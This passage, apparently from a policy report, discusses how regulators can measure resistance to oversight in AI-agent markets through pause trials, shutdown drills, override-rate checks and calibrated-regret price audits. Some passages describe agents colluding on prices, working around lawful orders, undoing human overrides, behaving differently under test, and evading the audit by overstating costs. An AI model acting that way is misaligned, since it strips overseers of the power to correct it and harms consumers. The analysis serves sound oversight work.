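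Small trials are also imprecise. If output normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, the error in measuring leakage is roughly 1 divided by the expected effect in percent. Pausing 5 agents for a week gives an error of 0.2, so if the measured leakage is 0.88, the true value could easily be 0.6, or it could be more than 1. Pausing 50 agents gives an error of 0.02. Repeating the small trial in 16 separate weeks would reduce its error to about 0.05.

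The regulator would do better to compare the whole market's output in weeks with and without a pause, choosing the weeks at random, or to compare the market with a similar one elsewhere. Comparing the 5 paused agents with the 95 active ones would exaggerate the effect of the pause, because the active agents bought more when the others stopped. The regulator should also keep the pause dates secret, since firms that knew them could stock up beforehand.

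### Quick recovery and slow recovery

Return time is easy to misread because either a fast or a slow return can be a warning sign. A system that resists correction returns quickly after a push, as the simulated sellers did after a forced price cut, while a system close to collapse returns slowly.

The link between slow recovery and collapse comes from research on tipping points. Suppose people harvest a fish population more heavily each year. At first it recovers soon after a bad season. As the harvest grows, the forces that restore the population weaken and each recovery takes longer. At the tipping point it stops recovering, and even a small shock can cause a collapse. Mathematicians call this slowing of recovery *critical slowing down*. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) proposed using it as a warning in systems as different as lakes,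 the climate and financial markets. The paper notes that the test pushes can be very small, so they need not tip the system over.

A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose a fraction *a* of any departure from normal remains a week later, and new random shocks arrive every week. If *a* is 0.5, the system regains half the lost ground in one week. If *a* is 0.9, recovering that much takes more than six weeks.

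Slow recovery also leaves traces in ordinary data, so an observer may not need to push the system at all. Each week's level resembles the previous week's more closely, and the effects of shocks pile up. The variance of the system's level is

σ² ÷ (1 − *a*²)

where σ² is the variance of the weekly shocks. When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples, so the typical swing doubles in size although the shocks are no larger.

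*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes a large experiment in which these signs appeared in a lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Researchers gradually added top predators to the lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison.

Financial markets have not followed the same pattern. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found no critical slowing down in the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Prices did become more variable before each crash, but over 115 years rising variability gave 16 strong warnings, and no crisis followed seven of them. When a crisis did follow, it came between three months and five years later. Guttal and colleagues suggest that growing shocks can cause a crash even if the market's ability to recover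 has not weakened.

Critical slowing down can also be a misleading warning sign outside finance. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signs although they have no tipping point. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* notes that the method suits only one of at least four kinds of tipping, the kind in which a slow change in conditions wears away the system's stability. Detecting even that kind requires long records with frequent readings.

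Suppose that regulators push prices down by 10 percent in two overpriced markets. Prices in the first market recover half of the drop in a week, and prices in the second take more than six weeks to do the same. An ecologist could be right to worry about the second market, because slow recovery may mean that it is close to a tipping point. A regulator who wanted prices to stay down could also be right to worry about the first, because its prices rise again so quickly.

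The same ambiguity arises when one market changes over time. If its return time lengthens from one week to six after a reform, the reform may have weakened the sellers' ability to restore a high price, or the market may be heading for a breakdown. The regulator could find out which by looking at how the market recovers from disturbances nobody wants, such as a supplier's failure. If deliveries also take longer to recover than they used to, and swing more widely, the whole market may be losing stability. If deliveries recover as fast as ever and only the overcharge stays down, the reform is probably working. Even then the market could crash, since the stock markets that Guttal and colleagues studied crashed without slowing down first.

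### Shutdown drills

In a *shutdown drill*, operators stop part of a system for a set time to find out what people would lose without it. Google does this with Chubby, an internal service that many of its other services use. If Chubby has been more reliable than promised in a quarter, engineers deliberately take it down. Teams that depend on it too heavily then find out during a short, controlled outage.

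Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) already makes the banks and insurers it supervises set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption they could tolerate, measured in time and sometimes in other ways too. A bank might imagine its payments service stopping for a day, then for two, and so on until the stoppage would threaten the bank itself or the country's financial stability. The limit applies even at the busiest times, and the bank has to assume that a disruption will happen, however unlikely it seems. It must be able to stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios, even if an outside company provides part of the service.

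Each bank sets these limits for its own services, and the PRA did not design them to measure resistance. A regulator could not add them up to predict what would happen if it suspended an AI model on which every bank relied, because a bank that can manage for two days by sending customers elsewhere can't do so if the other banks have stopped too. Measuring dependence on a shared model would require a joint drill, perhaps starting with a few minor services at each bank.

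Drills have to get longer in stages, because losses rarely grow in proportion to time. A port that loses its AI scheduler for an hour may lose almost nothing, since its crews already have their next jobs. After a day, ships are queuing outside and lorries have nowhere to unload, so multiplying the first hour's losses by 24 would badly underestimate the total. Organisers also need to decide in advance when they would call a drill off. Accidental outages can provide some data on stoppages too long to test safely.

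The longest tolerable stoppage is most useful when compared with an estimate of how long a correction would take. In the valve scenario, hospitals had enough cartridges for ten days, but manufacturers needed six weeks to trace every part. A drill a year earlier could have revealed that gap while there was still time to build up stock or keep better records. A decline in the longest tolerable stoppage also shows that dependence is growing, even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, a port might have managed for five days without its scheduler last year but only one day this year.

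### Signs in everyday records

The remaining indicators come from records that organisations already keep or could easily start keeping.

The number of actions agents take between an alarm and a human decision depends on how fast they act and how long people take to respond. If purchasing agents sign 40 contracts a minute, and someone with authority takes 25 minutes to respond to an alarm, the agents sign 1,000 contracts in the meantime. The count should start from the first alarm, whether or not anyone read it. At Knight Capital, the first alarms were emails that arrived before the market opened.

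Only the contracts that nobody can undo pose a lasting problem. If every contract became final only after an hour, the manager in this example could still cancel all 1,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such clearance periods for deals between companies' agents. They slow down business, but they help even when people can't decide any faster.

An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 of an AI's decisions and correctly change 200, or 2 percent. That could mean the AI is very accurate or the reviewers are barely looking. To find out, the organisation plants some known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and the reviewers catch 30 percent of them. If real errors are about as hard to spot, the AI made roughly 670 errors and the reviewers missed about 470. The institute suggests comparing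 what reviewers catch when they have plenty of time with what they catch under a normal workload. A large difference means they are overloaded, and more training won't help much.

An organisation should also check whether its overrides last. In the housing scenario, the minister stopped the agency from refusing claims over missing documents, but the agency then refused nearly all the same people for another reason. If an organisation overrides 200 refusals in January and 180 of those claimants have been refused again by June, the system has undone 90 percent of the correction.

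The machine share is becoming easier to measure in some places. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the shop and both banks recognise purchases made by AI agents. Agents that don't declare themselves can still use websites built for people, so any measured share is a minimum. A high share also doesn't prove resistance. A more useful figure might be the number of dealings in a row without a person involved. In the valve scenario, the barred part changed hands several times before anyone who might recognise it saw it.

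Similarity is the hardest of the four to measure, because firms often have good reasons to act alike. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which can all reasonably charge more during the week because they all know demand is higher then. A regulator could avoid this problem by giving each firm's system the same set of invented cases and comparing the answers.

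Some agreement would happen by chance. If two firms' systems each choose to buy in 80 percent of cases, and decide independently, they will make the same choice 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement in 90 percent of cases would be well above chance, and might mean that the firms use the same model. The regulator also needs to know who owns each agent, because a regulator can learn little about the market from agreement among a thousand agents if they all belong to one person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

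### Auditing prices

A regulator may be able to detect a problem with pricing algorithms without intervening or looking inside the software. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a statistical audit that uses a seller's sales records. It measures *calibrated regret*, which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one.

The calculation has three steps:

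1. Group the weeks in which the seller charged the same price.
2. For each group, estimate what every other price would have earned, keeping the rivals' prices as they were.
3. Pick the best replacement price for each group, add up the extra profit, and divide by the total number of weeks.

In the wood-pellet market, a shop charging $17.50 could have earned $520 more a week by cutting its price to $14.70 while the other shops kept theirs, so its regret is $520 a week. A shop in a competitive market would already be charging its most profitable price, so its regret would be about zero.

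The audit detects tacit collusion because it holds the rivals' prices fixed and so ignores the threat of retaliation that kept the pellet shops from cutting their prices. It also runs into an old legal objection from a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, in which Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". But a regulator could use the audit to require every pricing program to keep its regret low, without telling firms how to think about their rivals. Hartline and colleagues show that well-performing programs can do this at little cost.

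The method is unusual because it can reveal a collective problem by checking sellers one at a time. It works because the records come from the real market, with the real competitors in it. Laboratory tests are less reliable, since nobody can try every situation a program might meet, and a program could behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Reading what the agents write is no substitute either. In September 2026, Lee and Park reported that GPT-5, whose stated reasoning best matched what drove its prices, still kept them above the competitive level.

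The audit looks for a replacement for each price separately, so it can catch problems that a simpler comparison with one fixed price would miss. Suppose a hotel earns $10,000 a week by charging one price on weekdays and another at weekends. The best single price would have earned $9,500, so the simpler test would find nothing wrong. But if lowering both prices would have brought in $11,000, calibrated regret is $1,000. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, also found that one seller can manipulate another into charging high prices much of the time, with both profiting and both passing the simpler test.

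An auditor needs to know the price in each period, the quantity sold, and the probabilities with which the program chose among its possible prices. The first version of the audit also required the program to try every price occasionally, so that the auditor could estimate what each would have earned. Many sellers would dislike that, if only because they prefer prices like $2.99 to $3.00. The 2025 version drops the requirement. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the worst outcome the data allow, and the seller passes if its regret is low even then. A pass covers only the period in the records, so the same program could fail later.

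The main loophole is that a seller can overstate its costs. Auditors usually don't know exactly what a product costs the seller, so they accept any figure within a plausible range, and the seller passes if its regret is low at any cost in that range. Pellets cost the shops $10 a bag. If the auditor assumed a cost of $12, a shop charging $17.50 would appear to have a regret of only about $150 a week. At an assumed cost of $14.26, its regret would appear to be zero, because $17.50 would be the most profitable price at that cost.

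A seller can pass the audit without lying. In simulations by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, Q-learning programs that used their true costs settled on high prices. The audit caught them when it allowed only a narrow range of costs, but not when the range extended far above the true figure. The researchers therefore suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in that trade, as well as setting a firm rule that every program must pass. A seller can also ignore information that would have led it to charge less, and the audit can't penalise this if the auditor doesn't know the seller has the information.

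### Who could run these tests?

A company can pause its own agents whenever it likes, and a marketplace can write drills and data-sharing into its terms. Neither can test a system that extends beyond its own customers, and both may prefer not to find out whether the system resists oversight if they profit from it. A regulator has a better reason to investigate but needs legal power to interfere with firms that may have done nothing wrong.

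British competition law now provides one such power. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* allows "implementation trials", in which a remedy applies for a limited period. According to the law firm RPC (2024), the Competition and Markets Authority can make businesses try out a proposed remedy to assess its likely effectiveness. The law firm Freshfields (2025) reports that the power came into force on 1 January 2025. In some of its work, the authority can also require a company to generate information or keep records that it otherwise wouldn't, which might include the data for a regret audit.

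If the pellet shops were in Britain, the authority could treat the four-week order on one shop as a trial, then try a remedy on all four shops before making anything permanent. It would need to keep collecting data after each remedy ended, because the pellet price recovered only after the order expired.

The authority can use this power only in its inquiries into whole markets, which take time, and only to test remedies to competition problems. A safety regulator that wanted to know whether a barred valve would return to hospitals would need a different law. The PRA's rules on disruption cover only banks and insurers, and they aim to ensure that firms can keep services running, not to find out whether an authority could stop those services.

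Tests across several countries or platforms have the weakest legal basis. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that nobody has arranged for the operators of shared services, such as registries of agents' tools, to halt them together. It is also unclear whether an operator that halted its service in an emergency would be protected from legal claims over the interruption, and one that did so only for a test would presumably have less protection. Until governments agree on something better, it may be most practical for each to run trials at home and share the results, including figures for any activity that moved abroad.

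### Harmful resistance and useful resilience

High leakage is good when the system has restored something people need. The PRA defines operational resilience as the ability to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from disruptions. A supply chain that works around a regulator's order may be using the same abilities.

Measuring harmful and useful effects separately can reveal a problem that a single combined figure would hide. In the valve scenario, leakage was 0.6 for unsafe cartridges but 1 for total supply, because suppliers replaced every cartridge that hospitals had lost. The regulator would want to reduce leakage to zero for unsafe cartridges while keeping it high for total supply.

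Comparing an order with an accident of the same size is also useful. Suppose 5 of the 100 pesticide agents broke down one week and the others replaced 88 percent of their purchases, just as they did when the regulator paused 5. The remaining agents would evidently be treating a lawful order like any other shortage. The regulator could then repeat the pause, but publish a notice explaining its purpose and require every agent to check for such notices. If leakage fell to 0.3, the agents had mainly lacked information. If it stayed at 0.88, the more likely cause would be their owners' incentives, which the regulator would have to change.

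These measurements can't show whether the order was right. That is for courts and the public to judge, and they need a way to challenge an order without relying on the system to quietly undo it.

A service can also be resilient even if the AI that runs it is easy to stop. Suppose two ports each lose no more than a tenth of their traffic when their AI scheduler fails. One switches within seconds to a second AI from another company, while the other has trained staff who can schedule ships by hand. If the authorities needed to halt all AI scheduling, only the port with trained staff could keep working.
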